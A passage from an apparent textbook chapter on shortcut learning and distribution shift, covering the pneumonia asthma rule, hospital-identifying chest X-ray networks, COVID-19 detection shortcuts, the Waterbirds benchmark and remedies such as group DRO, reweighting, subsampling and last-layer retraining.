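The ratio ρ separates the cases better than the hull does. A fresh photograph from the training distribution almost certainly lies outside the hull, but every event is exactly as likely in use as in training, so ρ is 1 and the classical guarantee applies in full. A photograph with a yellow corner also lies outside the hull, but its ρ is 0. The training photographs varied in fur, pose and lighting, so training could correct a function that handled those badly. The colour of the corner never varied, so training could not correct errors that appear only when it changes.

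## Hospital data and patterns created by how patients were selected

Hospital records contain many features that behave like the red corner pixel. Doctors decide who goes to intensive care, who gets which test and which scanner takes the picture, and these decisions leave patterns in the data. A network can learn such a pattern correctly and still mislead its users, because the pattern may not hold at another hospital or because doctors may use the network to change the decisions that produced it.

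### How asthma came to predict survival

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large multi-institution project from the mid-1990s that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which is cheaper and safer for them. Neural networks were the most accurate method, and on one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers nevertheless decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

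The reason came from another program, which learned readable rules from the same data. One rule stated that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls that the doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients, often straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of other patients. The records included asthma and survival, but none of the 46 features in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed described the treatment. A learning method therefore linked the better survival to asthma itself. *Transparent ML*, a set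 of slides by Caruana (2017), gives a second reason for the pattern: people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors see 1,000 asthmatics with pneumonia. They send 980 to intensive care, where 5% die, and 20 home, where 25% die. In total 54 die, or 5.4%. In the real dataset of 14,199 patients 10.9% died, so asthma would appear to halve the risk. The 5.4% is a correct estimate of how many asthmatics die under current care. But a doctor who is considering sending an asthmatic home needs the 25%, and only 20 of the records help estimate it, so there is almost no overlap for the combination of asthma and home care.

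A random held-out test could not reveal this, because doctors had treated the 4,352 patients set aside at random under the same policy as the 9,847 in the training set. In the invented example, a model that predicts a 5.4% risk for asthmatics has an average logarithmic loss of 0.21 on held-out asthmatics, compared with 0.35 for a model that predicts the 25% risk, so the dangerous model scores better. A trial that sent some asthmatics home at random would measure the risk directly, but Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical.

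Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had learned the asthma rule from the fact that the less accurate rule-based program had learned it, though nobody found the rule inside the networks. The inference seems safe, since logistic regression had learned the same pattern. The project could have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatics or by removing the asthma feature (though wheezing, another of the 46 features, might have carried part of the pattern). The researchers worried more that the networks might contain similar rules that nobody had noticed. For example, the networks might have learned such a rule about pregnancy if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care.

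In a 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus terms for a few pairs of features, so that experts can inspect and correct each curve. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The model also learned the asthma pattern, and it associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, two patterns the original project had not recognised. They suspect that early and intensive treatment explains these patterns as well, but they did not establish it.

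The curve for heart rate showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of 0, which meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. If another hospital recorded every patient's actual heart rate, patients with normal rates would be out of distribution.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under the care those patients actually get. The asthma rule is true for that purpose.

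### Recognising the hospital

With X-rays, the misleading pattern can be in the image itself. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network of Indiana hospitals. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling at Mount Sinai was also looser, counting reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

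Zech and colleagues trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia on held-out images.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The networks trained at one site did clearly worse at the other large site. In Indiana the drop was too small to distinguish from chance, partly because the data there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Surprisingly, the network trained on both sites scored 0.931 on the pooled images, far higher than on either hospital's images alone.

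This is possible because the AUC measures how often a patient with pneumonia is ranked above a patient without it. In about 73% of these pairs in the pooled test set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. Anyone who knows that pneumonia is more common at Mount Sinai can rank those pairs correctly without looking at the lungs. In about another 25%, both patients are from the same hospital, and guessing ranks half of those pairs correctly, which brings the total to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate.

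A network can identify which hospital an image came from. When Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which varies between sites. But the network didn't depend on the token. It divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or file compression may be responsible.

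The selection formula shows how pooling makes the hospital a shortcut. Let x be the token alone, and suppose that 5% of all patients have pneumonia. The token has no medical meaning, so the true chance of pneumonia given either hospital's token is also 5%. Suppose the pooled data come from one hospital where 9% of patients are ill and another where 1% are. The fraction r, by which selection multiplies the true chance, is then 9/5 = 1.8 for ill patients with the first token and 1/5 = 0.2 for ill patients with the second. A network trained on the pool correctly learns that the first token goes with a 9% chance of pneumonia and the second with a 1% chance, but neither rate helps it predict pneumonia at a third hospital. If 5% of the patients from each hospital were ill, r would be 1 and the token would not help predict pneumonia. In the real data, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as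 high at Mount Sinai as at NIH.

A pneumonia network that can recognise the hospital does not necessarily use that information to make its predictions. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two sites. In every dataset 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the sites changed.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, both sites pooled | AUC, Indiana |
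|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled test. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The evidence that doing so hurt their performance in Indiana is weaker. All four unbalanced networks did worse there than the balanced one, but with 39 cases the 95% intervals are wide: 0.552 to 0.730 for the network in the first row and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one.

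In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped this case with many others as examples of shortcut learning. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In their simplest example, a network learns to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners, so the network could use shape, size or position to tell them apart. When Geirhos and colleagues changed the positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been relying on position.

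The X-ray network trained on both sites had apparently learned something about pneumonia and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. Knowing the hospital cannot help to rank patients within it, yet the network still had an AUC of 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" therefore goes too far in saying that the network predicted well "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

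### Positive and negative images from different sources

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that appeared to detect the disease almost perfectly in chest X-rays. Few hospitals had released images of infected patients, so the groups took positive images from one source and negative images from another. A healthy patient whose X-ray had the first source's markings therefore had zero probability of being selected. In the data, the probability of COVID-19 given those markings was 100%, whatever the patient's true risk. Reweighting cannot correct this because the data contain no healthy patients with those markings to give more weight to.

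*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) recreated the design with two datasets. The positive images in the first came from a set of 408 X-rays that others had gathered from scientific articles and websites, and the 112,120 NIH images served as negatives. The second was meant to draw on more similar sources, and combined 1,596 images from positive patients with 96,270 negative images, all from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks were trained on each dataset and tested on both. Those trained on the first had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images but 0.76 on the Spanish ones, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Those trained on the Spanish data scored 0.995 on held-out images and only 0.70 on the other dataset. Taking both groups of patients from one region had not helped, perhaps because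 the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and at different times.

DeGrave and colleagues then produced saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left/right markers, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not normally use any of these to diagnose COVID-19.

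To check the maps, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. When they swapped the left/right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted probability for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, and the predicted odds rose more than 600-fold. Replacing random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These individual examples show that the networks could rely on such features, but not how often they did. The researchers also ruled out some other explanations for the drop. Performance did not improve with simpler networks, or when Spanish images were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

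They warn that even a test at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at unfamiliar hospitals. If either is related to infection at both the original and new hospitals, part of the external score comes from that relation. Zech and colleagues note that many NIH patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest tube, which treats the condition. A network that detects the tube might do well at any hospital and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department. The asthma rule would also pass an external test if doctors at the second hospital sent asthmatics to intensive care, as they did at the first.

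### The gap in 2025 and 2026

More recent networks often lose much less performance when tested on images from other hospitals. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, used 816,183 X-rays from seven collections to train large networks that had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, including Meta's DINOv3. In one test, they trained on 153,255 images from a Boston hospital and tested on images from NIH and Stanford. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), the AUC was only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points lower on these images than on those from Boston.

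Networks still perform poorly across other combinations of hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes networks trained on each of four public collections and tested on the others. When networks trained on the Spanish collection PadChest were tested on images from Boston or Stanford, their AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3. Different labelling conventions, rather than the images, may explain some of this drop. For breast masses, *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports an average drop of 0.12 on two outside datasets.

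A network can even score higher on external data than on internal data. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two kinds of network on the NIH images. For one of them, the average AUC fell from 0.857 on NIH images to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi. The two NIH figures differ because each comparison covers only the findings that NIH shares with the other site. A likely reason for the rise is that five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

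The AUC depends only on how a network ranks patients. To give a yes or no, the network also needs a threshold, and a threshold chosen at one hospital is far less reliable at another than the ranking is. At NIH, the same network detected 42% of the cases of fluid in the lungs (edema). At Stanford, with the NIH threshold, it detected 0.8%, or one patient in 121, although it still ranked patients with an AUC above 0.82. The higher rate of edema at Stanford cannot explain the drop, because the share of ill patients above a fixed threshold does not depend on how many ill patients there are. Either the images of ill patients differed in a way that gave them lower scores, or the radiologists at Stanford meant something different by edema.

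*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports a milder version from Thailand. At 13 outside hospitals, a chest X-ray system had an average AUC of 0.970, down from 0.994, but with its original threshold it detected only 67% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Networks can also produce too many false positives. *NeuroPlast* (2026) describes a network trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still detected 99.4% of pneumonias, but it also classified 41% of the healthy patients as ill. A skin-cancer network in the same paper detected 45% of melanomas in data from Vienna but only 19% in data from Barcelona.

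DeGrave and colleagues had recommended making methods such as saliency maps a condition for clinical use. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps can warn a doctor that a particular answer is wrong. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this number to an error detector based on the network's confidence. The detector's AUC never improved by more than about 0.01, and in Hanoi it got worse for one of the networks. Showing a heatmap next to each diagnosis therefore appears to do little to help a doctor spot errors. This is compatible with the earlier work, because DeGrave and colleagues used the maps to find shortcuts common to a whole dataset and checked them by editing images.

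Large medical models pretrained on data from many hospitals also encode which hospital the data came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that, in such models for tissue images, the medical centre was easier to predict from the internal features than the type of cancer. Classifiers built on those features tended to confuse cancers with other images from the same centre. Camelyon17, a benchmark of tissue images, tests for this weakness. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), a study of brain scans, cites work that extended the pathology result to 20 models and 34 centres, and other work in which models of brain-wave recordings identified the source dataset perfectly.

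On written records, deep networks sometimes outperform older methods. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) tested models on two outside sets of hospital records. On one, deep networks reached AUCs of 0.956 to 0.963 for detecting kidney injury at the time it occurred, compared with 0.686 for a standard method based on decision trees. On the other, one of the networks reached 0.864 for the same task but only 0.631 for predicting the injury 72 hours ahead.

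### Balanced samples, more hospitals and local retraining

One way to reduce the gap is to balance the sites, so that every hospital contributes the same proportion of ill patients. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, this almost eliminated the difference between the pooled score and the Indiana score (0.739 and 0.732), mostly by lowering the pooled score. The balanced network did no better in Indiana than the networks trained at a single site, and the network trained on all the unbalanced data from both sites scored higher there, at 0.815. That network had many more training images, so the comparison does not show that balancing is harmful. Balancing clearly made the pooled score a better estimate of performance at a new hospital. However, it requires both ill and healthy patients from every site, which the COVID-19 datasets did not have.

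The 0.815 is also some evidence that training on more hospitals helps, since the single-site networks scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana. However, the intervals overlap, and adding hospitals usually adds images as well. In *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026), a model trained at one site did badly on outside recordings, and models trained on several sources did better on data from those sources, but the study also could not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Artificial variety may help too. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, includes a network for finding multiple sclerosis in brain scans whose external AUC rose from 0.836 to 0.933 when its developers added computer-generated images to the training data. Most of the other performance drops in the review were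 small.

The evidence for local adjustment is strongest when the network still ranks cases well at the new hospital and only the threshold fails, as in Thailand. The hospital can then keep the network and choose a new threshold using its own labelled cases. Rare findings require a lot of labelling. If 1% of X-rays show the finding, a hospital must label about 10,000 to obtain 100 positive cases, and even then an estimated sensitivity of 80% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

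Retraining the whole network locally removes differences between hospitals, but the network can still learn shortcuts within a single hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the researchers noticed only afterwards that the emergency images had been stored with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so a network trained only at Mount Sinai could still use the scanner as a clue to whether a patient had pneumonia.

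Retraining a model on local data does not remove patterns that come from treatment. If a hospital sends pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care and retrains a pneumonia model on its own records, the model will again learn that asthma predicts a lower risk of death.

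## Waterbirds and failure on a rare group

In hospital records, a shortcut is mixed up with other differences between patients, and researchers can rarely change it on its own. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds in which they controlled the shortcut, the background of each image. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a picture of water or forest. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, puffins, mallards) as waterbirds and all the others as landbirds. A network has to tell the two kinds apart, and in the training set 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

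| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

(Some later papers print the same four counts with the bird names swapped.)

This problem is milder than the red corner pixel because there is overlap, as the training data includes some waterbirds on land. They make up 1.2% of the 4,795 images, so a network could get all of them wrong and still be right on 98.8% of the training images. A network that ignored the bird and answered from the background alone would score 95.0%. Land is a stronger clue than water, because there are 62 landbirds for every waterbird on land, but only about six waterbirds for every landbird on water.

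Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure accuracy. They report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, and an average that weights each group by its share of the training set. They trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, in the ordinary way for 300 epochs, or passes through the data. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

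### Why the network uses the background

Networks rely on the background partly because it helps them classify the birds. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a type of regression, that relying on a shortcut can lower the test loss as long as the distribution stays the same. But a network that recognised the birds perfectly would not need the background, so something must also keep networks from learning to recognise the birds well enough.

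One candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple functions. Researchers had mostly welcomed it as an explanation of why very large networks generalise at all. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined its harms in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They call one feature simpler than another if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as accurately as the feature allows. In one experiment, images in one class showed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and images in the other showed a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. The photographs alone allow 95.4% accuracy. Four standard networks trained on these images scored 100%, but they used only the digits. Shuffling the photographs between images did not change their answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

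Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones predict better. Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial data in which one simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and each of many complex features allowed 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature and stayed at about 95%. When the researchers removed that feature, the networks reached 100%. Combining several independently trained networks did not solve the problem.

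Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that most of the early evidence for extreme simplicity bias came from artificial datasets like these. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in real data. They recorded the same slices of prostate tissue twice, once with the usual stain and once in ten bands of infrared light, which carry information about the tissue's chemistry. Tumour detectors trained on the infrared images had an accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 83.9% for those trained on the stained images. The infrared images did contain the necessary information, because detectors scored 83.2% when trained on artificial stained images that another network had made from them. The researchers then removed all spatial detail, leaving one average spectrum per image. This reduced the infrared detectors'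 accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and the stained-image detectors' accuracy by more than 20 points. The infrared detectors had therefore learned almost nothing useful beyond the average spectrum.

Networks also tend to learn simple features first. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews several studies in which networks learned simple functions before complex ones. The same seems to happen on Waterbirds. After one epoch of ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to the 95.0% and 0% it would get by classifying birds from the background alone.

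At that point the 240 mismatched birds are the main reason for the network to learn more about birds, but a large network can memorise them instead. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains why it might. In the paper's linear model, training favours the solution with the smallest weights that fits the data, and every memorised example makes the weights larger. A network that uses the background has to memorise only the 240 exceptions. If a rule based on the bird itself were unclear on a tenth of all images (an invented figure), a network using that rule would have to memorise about 480, so training would favour the background rule. The argument assumes that both features are equally easy to learn, so it doesn't depend on simplicity bias. It requires only that the shortcut is less noisy than the right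 feature and has few exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of model size by fitting models with between 1 and 10,000 random features to Waterbirds, giving the rare groups extra weight. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 features, which was too small to fit every image. Models large enough to fit every image had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower. In artificial data with groups of equal size, the larger models also had lower error on the worst group.

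*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes the same process in terms of the loss. Memorising the exceptions brings the training loss to zero too early, so learning stops before the network picks up the better pattern. The paper adds that memorisation can help generalisation and is sometimes essential to it.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

The most direct remedy is to change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

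min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ L(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, g for a group, n_g for the number of its training images, and the sum runs over those images. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At every step it

1. picks a group at random and draws an example from it,
2. multiplies that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1,
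3. changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the example's loss, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Groups with a high loss thus gain influence over the parameters. But a network that fits every training image has almost no loss on any group, so the method has little loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with regularisation, which here means keeping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. In one experiment, they made the L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, 10,000 times as strong as usual. In another, they stopped training after one epoch. The table shows test accuracy on Waterbirds.

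| Regularisation | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One epoch | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation made ordinary training much worse on the rare group. A network that cannot fit every image will get some wrong, and errors on a small group add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty, ordinary training correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group even in the training set, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

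Accuracy also falls more between training and test for small groups. Under group DRO with the strong penalty, it dropped by 15.4 points for waterbirds on land and by 1.0 for landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss when deciding which group is worst, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In a final comparison with tuned settings, accuracy on the worst group was 91.4% with group DRO and 63.7% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was lower with group DRO, at 93.5% compared with 97.0%, which is a disadvantage if future images will have the same mix of groups as the training set.

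### Reweighting and discarding

Reweighting is a simpler method that gives each image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land. This reduces the effective sample size from 4,795 to about 650, which is low but workable. In the same tuned comparison, reweighting reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group.

This was due to regularisation and early stopping. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks on 10,000 small photographs of cats and dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how often a network classified an image as a dog, but after 1,000 epochs the effect had disappeared. When a majority vote over nine random seeds decided the prediction for each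 weighting, an average of 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image. Among networks that differed only in the seed, the average was 78%.

The reason lies in the usual loss for classifiers. Once a network gets every example right, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its scores. If an example lies at a distance m from the boundary between the classes and the scores have scale s, its loss is roughly exp(−s·m). Multiplying that by a weight w gives

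w · exp(−s·m) = exp(−s · (m − ln(w)/s)),

so the weight has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by ln(w)/s. For w = 256 that is 0.55 when s is 10, but only 0.0055 when s is 1,000. In the end the boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie and not on their weights. Daniel Soudry and colleagues had proved this for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, and the cat and dog experiments suggest that something similar happens in ordinary deep networks. An L2 penalty keeps the scale down and so restores part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not. Byrd and Lipton find this unsatisfactory, because the influence of the weights then depends on the strength of a penalty that has nothing to do with the shift one wants to correct.

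*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these experiments and came to the same conclusion, but the effect of reweighting can take a long time to fade. It took more than 100 epochs for a language model that developers normally train on a new task for three or four. Many projects that use reweighting probably benefit from it because they stop training early.

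Discarding images has a more lasting effect. Subsampling keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and a random 56 images from each of the other groups, for a total of 224, less than 5% of the data. A rule based on the background would now be wrong on half of these images, so a network using it would have to memorise that half to fit the training data. Sagawa and colleagues found that with subsampling, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average.

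Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods on Waterbirds and three other datasets, which contain celebrity faces, online comments and sentence pairs. They included the method of *Just Train Twice* (2021), which trains a network briefly, assumes that the images it gets wrong are exceptions to the shortcut, and trains a second network on data that repeats those images many times. For every method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The last column shows what happened to the four-dataset average when they chose by average accuracy instead, which requires no group labels.

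| Method | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, mean of four datasets | Change without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 73.5% | −15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 74.1% | −19.7 |
| Reweighting | 87.6% | 78.4% | −17.2 |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 78.8% | −10.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 80.5% | −14.9 |

The most surprising number is the 85.5% for ordinary training, which Sagawa and colleagues had measured at 60.0% with standard settings and 63.7% after a smaller search. Much of the gap on Waterbirds therefore depends on settings such as the learning rate and when training stops, and comparing a new remedy with a poorly tuned baseline will exaggerate the remedy's benefit. The differences between the last three methods on Waterbirds are within the margin of error. Group DRO leads the four-dataset average because of the sentence pairs, where it was more than eight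 points ahead of every other method. As in the cat and dog experiments, the best reweighting run on Waterbirds stopped early, after 3 epochs, while the best subsampling run continued for about 175. Idrissi and colleagues also ask whether these benchmarks represent a real problem, since a few hundred images are enough to do well on Waterbirds.

### Retraining only the last layer

All of these remedies are based on the assumption that the whole network needs different training. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) checked whether a network trained in the ordinary way had still learned to recognise the birds. They made versions of Waterbirds in which different proportions of birds matched their backgrounds, and tested the networks on the usual images and on birds on a plain grey background.

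| Matching birds in training | Worst group, usual images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Without a misleading background, all three networks recognised the birds almost equally well, and nearly as well as a network trained only on birds against grey (95.5%). Even the network that had never seen a mismatched bird had learned useful features for recognising birds, but the final layer, which adds up the features to produce an answer, gave too much weight to the background.

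Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained a network in the ordinary way and replaced only its last layer. They fitted the new layer to the remaining network's features, using a small dataset in which all four groups were equally large. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that reduces its reliance on irrelevant features. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the best result for group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Retraining the last layer takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even for a dataset of more than a million images.

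The balanced set came from the validation data, which complicates the comparison with group DRO. Waterbirds in the validation data are split evenly between the backgrounds, and its 1,200 or so images include well over 100 waterbirds on land, roughly twice as many as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues answer that nearly every competing method already uses these labelled images to choose its settings, so one might as well train on them. They also found that training on held-out images works considerably better than reusing training images.

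The network had also been trained on ImageNet first, so it may have learned its bird features there. To rule this out, they trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer recovered the lower half's feature almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. Recovery was poor only when the match was perfect and the lower half showed cars and trucks, the hardest case. Simplicity bias can therefore stop a network from learning the right feature, but a few exceptions in the training data are often enough to prevent that. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues later found that features from ordinary training were about as good as those from group DRO. *HSFM* (2026) likewise leaves the features unchanged and adapts only the final part of the network.

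A new last layer cannot use a feature that the network never learned. The infrared tumour detectors may have this problem, since Oh and colleagues report that a wide range of robustness methods failed to fix them.

### Groups without labels

Most of these methods need group labels. Invariant risk minimisation, another well-known remedy, needs similar labels. Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but its average across four datasets fell by almost 20 points when the validation data had no group labels either. Papers such as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still sort methods by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation or not at all.

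Group DRO can still help when the group labels are inexact. In a test on the celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's sex. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. However, lipstick is a useful substitute only because it is closely related to sex.

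Balancing group sizes isn't always enough, because which images represent a rare group can matter as much as how many there are. *Mind the Tail* (2026) studies how to choose a small training subset from Waterbirds. Random subsets gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. This rose to 63.7% when the random subsets had the same group sizes as the paper's own selection, which contained more mismatched birds. With those group sizes fixed, choosing difficult images lowered accuracy on the worst group to 52.2%, while choosing easy ones gave 64.0%.

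Large pretrained models have made the biggest difference where the rare groups are missing altogether. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) takes vision-language models, which are pretrained on images paired with text, and trains them further so that their features depend less on the background. Worst-group accuracy was above 90% even when every bird in the Waterbirds training set matched its background. Ordinary training of a ResNet-50 got 38.4% in the same condition. A model cannot learn from these images alone whether the label refers to the bird or the background. That information has to come from the earlier training and from the researchers, who knew that the background was irrelevant.

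Other recent methods use the same knowledge. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), an annotator spent just over four hours marking the birds in 287 images, which was enough to train a detector that separates birds from backgrounds throughout the training set. The paper also tests Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a general vision-language model, prompted to ignore the background.

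The shortcut in Waterbirds is known because Sagawa and colleagues put it there, but nobody knew about Mount Sinai's X-rays with reversed light and dark, so nobody could have labelled them in advance. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* reports that a network can do worse on one group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's images are more complex for it. A worst-group score covers only the groups that someone thought to define, so a network can score above 90% on it and still fail on a group that nobody has noticed.

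## ImageNet, its replacement test sets and the effect of broader data

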